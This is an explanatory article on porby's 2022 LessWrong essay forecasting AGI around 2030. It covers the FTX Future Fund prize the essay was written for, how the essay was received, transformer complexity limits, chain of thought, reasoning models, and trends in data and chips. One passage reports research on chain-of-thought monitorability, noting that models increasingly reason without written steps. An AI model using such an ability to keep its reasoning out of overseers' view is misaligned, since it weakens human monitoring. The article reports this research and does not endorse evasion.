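# porby's "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon" (2022) and its case for AGI around 2030

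## The 2022 post, the prize it was written for, and its reception

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* is an essay that porby, a pseudonymous user, published on 28 September 2022 on LessWrong, a forum for long posts about reasoning and the risks of AI. It forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. By AGI, porby means AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future or survival if it is misused or if its goals differ from ours (misalignment). The forecast's median date is about 2030, so porby thought it as likely as not that somebody would have built AGI by then.

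The forecast rests on porby's claim that "we've already captured way too much of intelligence with way too little effort" and that everything pointed to researchers capturing far more with very little additional work. The essay's third main idea is that anyone who tries to fit all the available evidence into one consistent view seems to end up with very weird conclusions. The essay defines intelligence as solving complex problems in pursuit of goals, and its argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious. The predictions also assume that the world stays "at least remotely normal", so a nuclear war in 2027 would not count against them.

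### What language models could do in September 2022

Most of the essay's evidence comes from language models. A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The post recommends a game in which the player guesses the next token. One commenter who tried it knew that the next word was "handling" but scored nothing, apparently because the token began with a space. During training, an optimization procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the guesses improve.

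The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the neural network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. It takes in all the tokens so far, uses a mechanism called attention to let each token's representation draw on others, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Each run of the model, called a pass, produces one token. To write a twenty-token sentence, the software runs the model twenty times, adding each new token to the end of the text and feeding the result back in. The models porby was writing about carried nothing from one pass to the next except that text. The computing done in a pass also stays within a fixed limit however hard the question is, and much of the essay's argument depends on how well the models did despite this.

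OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. According to porby, it could write stories with a little help, produce working code and hold a conversation, but it could not divide large numbers in one pass. By the time of the essay, Google had trained PaLM, a larger language model, and derived from it Minerva, which worked through math problems. DeepMind's Gato handled 604 different tasks, including some robot control, with a single transformer. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion generated images from written descriptions. A commenter on the post described the shock when GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, answered a question that the commenter had been about to use as a linear algebra exercise.

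When porby posted the essay, few people outside the field had used a large language model. ChatGPT came out two months later and GPT-4 the following March, so the first readers judged its forecast of AGI within eight years without having seen either.

### The Future Fund's prize

Porby wrote the essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded. Porby acknowledged this at the top: "Financial incentives work, apparently!" On 23 September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, announced prizes for work that would change its assumptions about AI. The fund relied on those assumptions to direct hundreds of millions of dollars, and he thought outsiders had not scrutinized them enough. He published three probabilities, which were his own and not necessarily the team's, and offered money to anyone whose analysis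 changed them enough.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% (no upper threshold) | not offered |
| Extinction or a drastically curtailed future through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

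The fund also offered smaller prizes, down to $15,000, and $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, even if it did not change the probabilities. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was to review some of the entries independently and could recommend awards that the fund had not made.

A median of 2030 for AGI lies well beyond the first upper threshold. Someone who gives even odds of AGI by 2030 must give at least 50% by 2043, and reaches 75% if half of the remaining probability falls between those years. A judge whom porby fully persuaded would have passed the $500,000 threshold and quite possibly the $1.5 million one. But the prize depended on changing the fund's view, and Beckstead's view was far from porby's.

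He had built his forecast from general considerations. He believed computers would eventually do what brains do, and he took a starting probability from a report by Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson's method gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 before any detailed modeling. He then allowed for progress in hardware and algorithms, while remaining extremely unsure how much computing power AGI would need. He wrote that this left him with a probability spread across the rest of the century, about twice as dense at the start as at the end, with a long tail after 2100. Taken literally, that distribution gives a roughly 7% chance of AGI by the beginning of 2030 and a median in the early 2080s, half a century after porby's.

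Progress in deep learning had impressed Beckstead enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but he was "not impressed enough by any positive argument for such short timelines" to move far from his models. The essay had to change this view, so most of it is a positive argument that AGI would arrive soon, based on what existing systems could already do and how much hardware companies were already buying.

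It is less clear whether the post's form suited the judge. Beckstead said he liked explicit probabilities and deductively valid arguments with carefully examined premises. The post gives explicit probabilities, but the rest is a conversational collection of cases and intuitions, in what one commenter called a "manic writing style".

### Two definitions of AGI

The fund and porby defined AGI differently. Beckstead asked entrants to imagine a world in which computer programs can do any job a human can, for $25 an hour or less, and there are companies with AI managers and AI workers. AGI would count as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one in that world. The systems would not have to replace every worker, and human extinction caused by AI would count automatically.

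The fund's test is based on what AI has done to the world, while porby's is based on what a system could do in the wrong hands or with the wrong goals. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can design a pathogen capable of ending civilization, but the system costs thousands of dollars an hour to run and the laboratory never sells access. It would be AGI by porby's definition as soon as it worked, but not by the fund's, because it would not have changed the economy or killed anyone.

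Conversely, the fund's condition might be met without porby's. Programs that could do every job could do the jobs of virologists and generals, so they would surely meet porby's condition, but the fund would have accepted less. Thousands of separate, cheap programs could drive, keep accounts, read medical scans and run warehouses, with none able to plan outside its own field. Together they might transform the economy as deeply as the fund required without any of them threatening humanity's survival.

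In the post, porby calls its definition of AGI "slightly more strict" than the fund's and expects only a small gap in time between the two. The second example fits that description, but the first does not, because porby's AGI arrives earlier in it. A small gap still seems a fair guess if the abilities that make a system dangerous are largely the ones that make it useful. The guess would be wrong if regulation, cost or caution kept a dangerous system out of the economy for years.

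The difference also matters for anyone who wants to score the forecast. Economic statistics would reveal a transformation of the fund's kind. No statistic reveals what a system could do if somebody misused it, and short of a disaster people will have to infer it from tests. One commenter on the post saved a copy to the Internet Archive in October 2022, so that in 5 to 15 years readers would have a record of porby's ability to predict, and wrote that it should be obvious by then whether the forecast had come true. That is optimistic for a definition with an "if" in it. Another commenter complained that the definition was loose enough to fit many potential technologies that had nothing to do with general intelligence. (The archivist also got a reply on the ethics of the exercise: people who have made wrong predictions may deserve more trust than people who have made none.)

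### What became of the entry

The fund did not plan to read everything. Beckstead expected a large prize to go to someone whose published arguments drew a lot of positive attention or reached the judges through people they trusted. The essay attracted such attention early. On 13 October Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, curated it, adding it to the few posts that the site recommends to all its readers. He wrote that he had come back to it every few days since it appeared. It gathered graphs and numbers he had not seen in one place before, and although he disagreed with parts of it, it had moved him "towards a bit shorter timelines", a subject he had already spent hundreds of hours on.

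Habryka's "a bit" is modest, but he knew the existing arguments well, and such readers are hard to persuade. Another commenter found the essay persuasive but did not change their mind about AGI before 2030, and instead raised their probability for the years after. That response was nearly as good for the fund as Habryka's, since the prize money was tied to the probability of AGI by 2043.

The fund never gave its verdict because FTX collapsed in early November. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's staff resigned on 10 November, six weeks after porby posted. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they would try to answer questions in a personal capacity. Beckstead later added a note to the prize announcement saying that FTX had filed for bankruptcy and that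 it now seemed "very unlikely" that anyone would receive the prizes.

On 21 November, Schukraft (2022) announced in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, would run a replacement contest. Work first posted after 23 September would be eligible, including entries written for the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered much less money, $225,000 in all, split into six prizes of between $25,000 and $50,000. Its questions were about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe given AGI by 2070. It defined AGI much as the Future Fund had, as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so they all thought AGI by 2043 was less likely than porby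 thought AGI by 2030 was.

For this contest, porby wrote a new version of the post, which porby (2023) called "a pretty big edit". The original had covered both the arrival of AGI and the danger from it. The new version covered only timelines, in line with a rule that each essay should target one of the two questions. It updated several arguments and added a large new section, which porby redacted from the public copy out of concern about what it might help others build. Open Philanthropy had told entrants not to post hazardous material publicly and had provided a form for sharing it privately with its staff. The original stayed up unchanged as a historical record and, porby said, because someone had made a nice voiceover for it.

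The public copy on Manifund, a funding platform, is dated 29 May 2023, two days before the deadline. Manifund's *AI Worldviews* page let authors sell shares in any prize their essays might win, so investors could support an entry and bet on the judges' decision.

On 29 September 2023, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners out of 135 submissions, and porby was not among them. Only one winning entry had a title about the timing of AGI, and its argument contrasted with porby's forecast. In it, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI, aligned or unaligned, within 30 years. The other five entries were about AI risk.

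This is weak evidence against porby's argument. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and that the judges had liked some entries for their clear arguments while rejecting their conclusions. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether an essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs. An essay could score badly on that measure because it was wrong or because the judges had already seen its main points.

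LessWrong's users also judged the essay in the site's annual review, which looks back at posts after a year or so to see which have lasted. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the site published 5,330 posts in 2022, 168 reached the final vote, and 333 people voted. The essay came 53rd, though it is numbered 52 in the published list, which starts from zero. It was three places short of the top 50, which LessWrong singled out for special presentation. It finished ahead of two other posts about how soon AI might transform the world, *The next decades might be wild* at 101st and *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* at 152nd.

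## The argument that much of intelligence is computationally easy

Beckstead had asked for a positive argument for short timelines, and the first half of *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* is an attempt at one. Porby never sets it out formally, but it comes to five steps:

1. A single pass does a fixed amount of computation however hard the problem is.
2. Some tasks need more than any fixed amount. Porby's example is the division of ever larger integers.
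3. The same models nevertheless write working code and solve competition mathematics.
4. So these abilities need much less computation than people had thought.
5. Letting a model compute for longer removes the limit, and doing so takes no new paradigm.

In the fourth step, porby argued that programs under a severe restriction already do much of what we call intelligence, so once someone removes the restriction, there may be little left to invent. "There may not need to be any other breakthroughs," porby wrote. Porby posed this step as a question, "Could the kind of intelligence we care about be algorithmically simpler than integer division?", and immediately said that the literal answer is no, because a generally intelligent agent can divide.

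Suppose someone asks a model to divide 7,406 by 23. To answer immediately, the model must either recall the result, 322, or do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. If it writes out the long division instead, one pass only has to work out that 23 goes into 74 three times. The next few passes write down the remainder, 5, and bring down the 0 to make 50. Each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote, so the written text serves as the model's memory. A longer number needs more lines of working, but the difficulty of each line stays about the same. Researchers call this kind of working a chain of thought.

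### What a single pass can and cannot do

A commenter, FireToDust, objected to the phrase "constant time" because a transformer does calculations for every token of the input, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the input's length. Porby replied that the claim assumed a bounded context, a maximum number of tokens that the model can read. That makes the claim true but rather uninformative. Any machine with a maximum input size does a bounded amount of work, so a pocket calculator dividing eight-digit numbers also runs in constant time.

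A better version of the claim is about depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats one pass through the model as a circuit with a fixed number of layers. A longer input makes the circuit wider without adding layers, so the model can do more operations in parallel but no more in sequence.

The complexity class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when their size grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and can take any number of inputs. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. The proof allows the model's numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

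Division is in TC0. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved this in 2002, twenty years before porby's essay, so a circuit for dividing longer numbers has to be wider but never deeper. Porby had called the transformer "provably incapable of internally dividing large integers" because large enough numbers would require too many internal steps. The proof fails, since the number of steps need not grow. This doesn't mean that GPT-3 could divide. Membership in TC0 doesn't guarantee that a transformer can do the task, let alone that training will find out how, and any particular model has a fixed width as well as a fixed depth. (Porby's other example, checking whether parentheses balance, is also in TC0, because it comes down to counting.)

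A better example is a long chain of dependent steps. Suppose five cups, labeled A to E, are in a row. Swapping the first and second cups gives BACDE, then swapping the second and fifth gives BECDA, and swapping the first and third gives CEBDA. A model can follow any list of swaps that fits in its context if it writes down the row after each one. If it must give the final row immediately, it can use only the computation in its layers, and no known method does this at constant depth for lists of every length.

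He and colleagues tested a closely related puzzle, in which each item on the list is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 items. Models that wrote a running result after each item solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased those results. Models trained to answer directly did well on short lists, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the lists got too long. Models with more layers could handle longer lists before this happened.

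However, a circuit can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This handles 128 rearrangements in seven rounds, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. The theorem is about lists that grow without end, so a deep model might in principle handle any list a person would bother to write. Applying if-then rules until they yield nothing new is a harder case, since no comparable shortcut is known.

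Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how much the written steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight at best. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can solve the cup puzzle. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These results assume slightly idealized transformers, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for that many steps would probably be impractical. Still, they come close to proving the last step of porby's argument, that letting a model write and reread its own working expands what the same design can compute.

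This argument is only close to a proof because nobody has shown that the larger classes are in fact larger. The cup puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, a constant-depth circuit could solve the puzzle. In January 2026 the separation was widely believed but unproven, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). AI has since settled many questions in complexity theory, but apparently not this one. It is absent from the theoretical computer science titles that Fortnow listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) after a mass release of AI proofs in October, and from Aaronson's 25 November survey of the latest results, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

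Wide belief in a conjecture is also weaker evidence than it was. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) mentions an algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which complexity theorists had used for years as a standard assumption. However, if the numbers inside a transformer have constant precision, one pass falls into a smaller class, AC0, which lacks majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 is smaller than NC1, so the limit is certain for that model of a transformer.

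The formal results leave a gap in porby's argument. GPT-3 needed 500 passes in sequence to write a program of 500 tokens. Its successes therefore show that coding breaks down into small steps that each fit within a fixed amount of computation, not that the whole task does. Porby partly acknowledged this, remarking that the more incremental a sequence is, the less the model has to compute at each step. The revised conclusion is less startling than "simpler than division", but it still supports a forecast that AGI will arrive soon, because it implies that models can reach hard abilities through many easy steps.

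### Objections in the comments

ESRogs asked why any of this was surprising, since humans can't divide in one step either and no finite system could do it for arbitrary integers. This is a fair objection to the post's surprise, but it does little to weaken the argument, which depends on what the models can do despite the restriction. The comparison with humans even helps porby, since people don't write programs in one step either.

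The commenter mocny-chlapik took unreliable addition as a sign that the models were associative memories, which retrieve things similar to what they have seen, and had never learned the procedure for addition. Porby answered that this made the situation more alarming, because models with "blatant holes" were still a warning that "the problems we thought are hard are not hard", and slightly less limited designs might do far more. The discussion then turned to chess, which people had thought required intelligence until machines played it well using a heuristic. Another commenter replied that nobody had shown human intelligence to be anything other than a set of heuristics, and asked what would be left for humans if every ability that a machine acquires stops counting as intelligence.

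One objection, from nlholdem, was that all these systems are shallow and that, with a nearly infinite training set, a pattern-matcher can look just like a system that reasons. As evidence, nlholdem cited *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), in which Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier transformer, on small logic puzzles made of facts and if-then rules. BERT scored almost perfectly on new puzzles generated in the same way as its training set, but did much worse on puzzles of the same kind generated differently. Zhang and colleagues also showed that some setting of BERT's parameters would solve the puzzles correctly, so the network was capable of the right procedure, but training had found statistical shortcuts instead.

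Porby agreed that the models were shallow and called this "a big part of what my post is about". If shallow pattern-matching solves a problem, the problem was easier than people thought. I think this answer works for any task that models perform reliably on unfamiliar examples. It is weaker against the experiment, where performance fell as soon as the examples changed. A shortcut that works only on familiar puzzles is little evidence of how hard the puzzles are.

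Florian Dietz, who works on basic AI research, made a related point using psychologists' distinction between System 1 (fast, intuitive thought) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thought). He wrote that every existing model used System 1, and that researchers had merely found ways to rephrase System 2 tasks so that System 1 could do them. He saw the switch to System 2 as the major remaining hurdle. He and porby largely agreed about what was missing but disagreed about how hard it would be to add.

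Porby also challenged anyone who thought deep learning would stall to explain what kind of computation transformers perform, and to show that it happens to be sufficient for everything the models had been tested on but nothing more worrying. The formal results meet part of this challenge by showing that a single pass is limited to TC0, but that limit no longer applies once the model writes its steps down.

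### The MATH benchmark

The strongest numerical evidence in the post concerns MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), when the best model they tested solved 6.9% of the problems. For comparison, they gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, three others got between 65% and 75%, and a US olympiad veteran and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist each got 90%.

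The researchers then estimated that, if accuracy kept rising with model size as it had so far, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3 has. They concluded that scaling alone was impractical and that progress would need new algorithms.

Professional forecasters were less pessimistic, but their predictions were still far too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, commissioned predictions from the forecasting company Hypermind. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022 and not to reach about 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on 30 June 2022. It had 540 billion parameters, less than four times as many as GPT-3.

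Hyperion objected that beating most people at MATH proves little, because most people are bad at competition problems and a test that few humans practice for is a poor measure of general intelligence. The human sample was also tiny. Another commenter, with some experience of both kinds of contest, felt that competition mathematics draws more on general reasoning than competitive programming does. Hyperion is right that the score alone can't show how intelligent a model is. The score is much stronger evidence about forecasts, because the forecasters knew exactly what the test was and still missed by a factor of four.

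The result doesn't fit porby's argument well, however. Minerva had trained on a large collection of mathematical text and wrote out its solutions step by step. Its main score came from generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer; with one solution per problem it got 33.6%. The MATH result is therefore poor evidence that competition mathematics needs little computation, though it is good evidence that existing models improved greatly when they could write out their steps and make many attempts, without needing anything close to 10^35 parameters.

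### From written steps to reasoning models

In their exchange, nlholdem thought that adding "actual reasoning" would be very hard, given decades of failed attempts to build symbolic systems. porby feared that a model built for reasoning might appear in under two years. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, sixteen days before the essay's second anniversary. OpenAI had trained it to work through a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1-preview solved about 45% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad, at the first attempt. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved about 9%. On MATH, o1-preview scored 85.5% and GPT-4o scored 60.3%.

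Porby was clearly right here, and the prediction was specific enough to have failed. The result also answers Dietz, because the deliberate reasoning he thought was missing arrived within two years, through training a model to make better use of its own text. Whether it came "without a new paradigm" depends on whether reinforcement learning counts as one. Porby had asked what would happen if researchers embraced incremental reasoning "architecturally", but the decisive change was in the training. One commenter came closer, writing that advances in reinforcement learning would be much more worrying than training on large datasets.

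Arithmetic had looked like a barrier to experts as well. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers, and that an AI able to fill in the details of his informal proofs was a long way off. In November 2026 he quoted that passage and admitted he had failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves in less than five years. By then OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. One proved the unique games conjecture, a central question about how well algorithms can approximate solutions to hard problems. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

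He et al. tested how much reasoning models depend on their written steps. They let open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reason about problems from MATH and the AIME, then erased the reasoning and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The models had learned to rely on their written steps, so the drop doesn't measure the best that a single pass could do on such problems, which remains unknown.

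Models are also getting better at working without written steps. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. That favors porby's original intuition. The theorems limit what one pass can do as problems grow ever longer, but on problems of ordinary length, better token predictors keep doing more with the same kind of computation.

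### Whether transformers are special

Porby argued that progress didn't depend on one lucky design. If it did, a forecast built on transformers would be fragile. In Porby's view, transformers had become dominant because they came early and trained well on many chips in parallel, and much of their structure looked arbitrary. GPT-3 and BERT each use a different half of the original design. If transformers stopped improving, researchers would still have several other approaches to try.

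The evidence was thin. Porby cited RWKV, a recurrent network without attention that apparently matched transformers of similar size. RWKV carries a running summary forward from token to token instead of looking back at the whole text. Porby conceded that nobody had data on how such a design would perform at 70 billion parameters, and asked how much readers would bet against it.

Darcey, an academic, argued that if a slightly better design than the transformer had been easy to find, somebody would have found it, since companies like Google had presumably assigned teams to look for alternatives after 2017. Porby replied that researchers had practical reasons to keep using transformers. For porby's own interpretability work, a transformer was the obvious choice because a new design would take longer to build and be harder for other people to use. Porby also described transformers as "more like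 a canvas than some fixed Way To Do Things", with plenty of room for improvement, but said a leap to another design remained possible.

Darcey's doubt has held up in one respect, since no attention-free design has displaced the transformer at the frontier. The leading open-weight models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, are all transformers. Hybrid designs have gained ground, though. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025), three of every four layers replace standard attention with a recurrent mechanism that needs less compute, and Alibaba kept this approach for Qwen3.5 in 2026. MiniMax, however, returned to full attention in its M2 model after using a hybrid. So parts of the transformer are replaceable, as porby said, but there is little sign yet of the five other paths, which the forecast hasn't needed because transformers have kept improving.

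### The evidence porby withheld

Porby deliberately gave few details about the most important step, how models would move beyond a fixed amount of computation per answer. Porby wrote only that the method works, that it was already happening, and that some of what porby had come across was cause for concern. The large section porby added in 2023 is redacted. Porby considered the withheld material the best evidence for the forecast.

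In 2022, a skeptic could check the claims about GPT-3 and MATH but had to take the central claim on trust. Dietz's view that a major hurdle remained was just as reasonable on the public evidence. Chain-of-thought prompting was already public and gave the central claim some support, but improving scores with a prompting technique does not establish a path to AGI.

The evidence porby withheld matters much less now, because reasoning models publicly provide the same kind of evidence. But this doesn't prove that porby foresaw the method. The withheld idea may have been reinforcement learning on written steps, or it may have been a new architecture that nobody has made work, in which case the prediction came true for a different reason.

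## The argument that data and hardware would not run out

Porby's forecast depended on models continuing to improve for years, and in 2022 the two obvious obstacles were possible shortages of training text and chips.

### The Chinchilla result

The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Until 2022 most laboratories chose large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In spring 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. The Chinchilla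 result showed that laboratories had trained their large models on too little data for their size. The best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind also fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.25. For Chinchilla, they are 0.08 and 0.16. By this formula, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would still do slightly worse than Chinchilla.

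Many people read this as a limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, should have been trained on about 11 trillion tokens, but it was trained on only 780 billion. Leo P., a commenter on porby's post, cited *chinchilla's wild implications*, a July 2022 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, which argued that language models were now limited by data rather than size. Another commenter, mocny-chlapik, thought the paradigm was nearly exhausted and complained that porby admitted a data bottleneck and then moved on to hardware. Roko compared the text on the internet to coal, a finite stock of "fossilized" intelligence that had powered an industrial revolution. He expected "one final AI winter" in the late 2020s and early 2030s, when the text ran low and somebody had to build AI that did more than copy humans.

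Porby saw the same result as good news, paraphrasing DeepMind's message as "you can get way better results for way less compute". Few researchers had worked on using data efficiently because making models larger had been enough, and porby expected that to change fast. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* lists several ways around a data shortage: models that partly generate their own training signal, more emphasis on reasoning, better training schedules, training on video as well as text, and paying for new data. Porby added that humans surpass GPT-3's general reasoning without reading trillions of tokens, so a more efficient way of learning must exist.

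### How the data forecasts turned out

Porby predicted that at least one large model would make progress on the shortage of training data by the end of 2022, and that effectively all new leading models would use some technique to address it by the end of 2023. Porby also predicted that in 2025 researchers would see a promising way around any shortage that still stood in their way.

The forecast for 2022 came true within weeks. In October, Google researchers trained PaLM on its own step-by-step answers, which raised its score on a set of grade-school math problems from 74% to 82%. In November, Meta released Galactica, which was trained on the same 106 billion tokens about four times without the usual loss of quality.

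The prediction for 2023 is hard to score because OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing how they trained their best models. Meta still did, and it mostly used more text, training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Laboratories were also moving away from Chinchilla's ratio toward more text per parameter, which uses up text faster. A small model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training one far longer than the ratio recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put frontier models at up to 100 times that ratio.

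Many people worried in 2024 and 2025 that text would run out. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had helped build GPT-3, told a large research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, a comparison Roko had also made. But Sutskever also named ways forward, including synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from) and using more computing power when a model answers. Porby had forecast that the field would not meet an obstacle with no promising workaround, so the forecast held, though by a smaller margin than the tone of the post would suggest.

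OpenAI's records show how real the slowdown was. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by the company's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The main figures, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

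The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were nearly three years apart, and that the large gains began with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan (2026) released in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time. Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's figures as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

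That is plainly right for 2026, but the same figures for 2023 to 2025 look very much like a plateau, at least at OpenAI. It matters to porby's argument whether a lack of text caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Either way, the return to rapid progress counts against the coal theory, because the stock of human text did not grow sevenfold in 2026.

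Reinforcement learning kept improving the models while pretraining stood still. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capabilities index and o3 scored 149. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page opened in 2024, the writer whose essay Leo P. had cited now says that frontier progress doubled in pace when reasoning models arrived in mid-to-late 2024. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models with the same pretraining loss improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of that progress came from outside pretraining, without better prediction of text.

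Porby was also right that researchers would turn to data. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and public model designs of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. Their largest runs used only about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's computing, and they warn that careful text selection probably matters less for large models, which can tolerate a lot of low-quality text. They didn't test synthetic data. They write that if it adds little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

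### Counting chips in GPT3s

To measure hardware, porby invented a unit called the GPT3, equal to the computing power of 1,000 Nvidia A100s, the standard AI chip of 2022. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and an A100 performs up to 156 × 10^12 operations a second at the precision porby chose. At full speed, a single chip would need about 2 × 10^9 seconds, or 64 years, to train GPT-3. A thousand chips would need 23 days, which porby rounded to a month.

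A thousand A100s could finish in a month, even though no real training run reaches full speed. The A100 works twice as fast at the lower precision that laboratories normally use for training, and at that precision the chips would need to run at about 39% of their maximum, which is realistic.

Porby then estimated how many of these units Nvidia was making. In the quarter to July 2022, its data center revenue was $3.806 billion. At $12,500 a chip, that is about 304,000 A100s. This works out to 3,300 chips a day, or a little over three GPT3s. A company that wanted 1,000 GPT3s would have needed about ten months of Nvidia's output, for about $12.5 billion. Google's revenue that quarter was about $70 billion, so it could have afforded them.

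Porby treated the growth of that revenue as evidence for the forecast. A sudden and lasting surge in demand for AI chips is more likely if AGI is near, because companies can then expect profits soon without needing fundamental discoveries. A temporary rush could happen either way, perhaps because companies are catching up after a breakthrough. Porby said that a sustained slowdown in demand across all the makers of such chips would count against the forecast.

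For a few months, that seemed to be happening. Nvidia's data center revenue slipped to about $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023, and in May porby called the revenue forecasts the post's largest miss. Weeks later, porby found that revenue had already recovered. In a review added to the original page that December, porby wrote that the post's scenario of fivefold growth in three years "seems conservative".

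| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data center revenue | Multiple of July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
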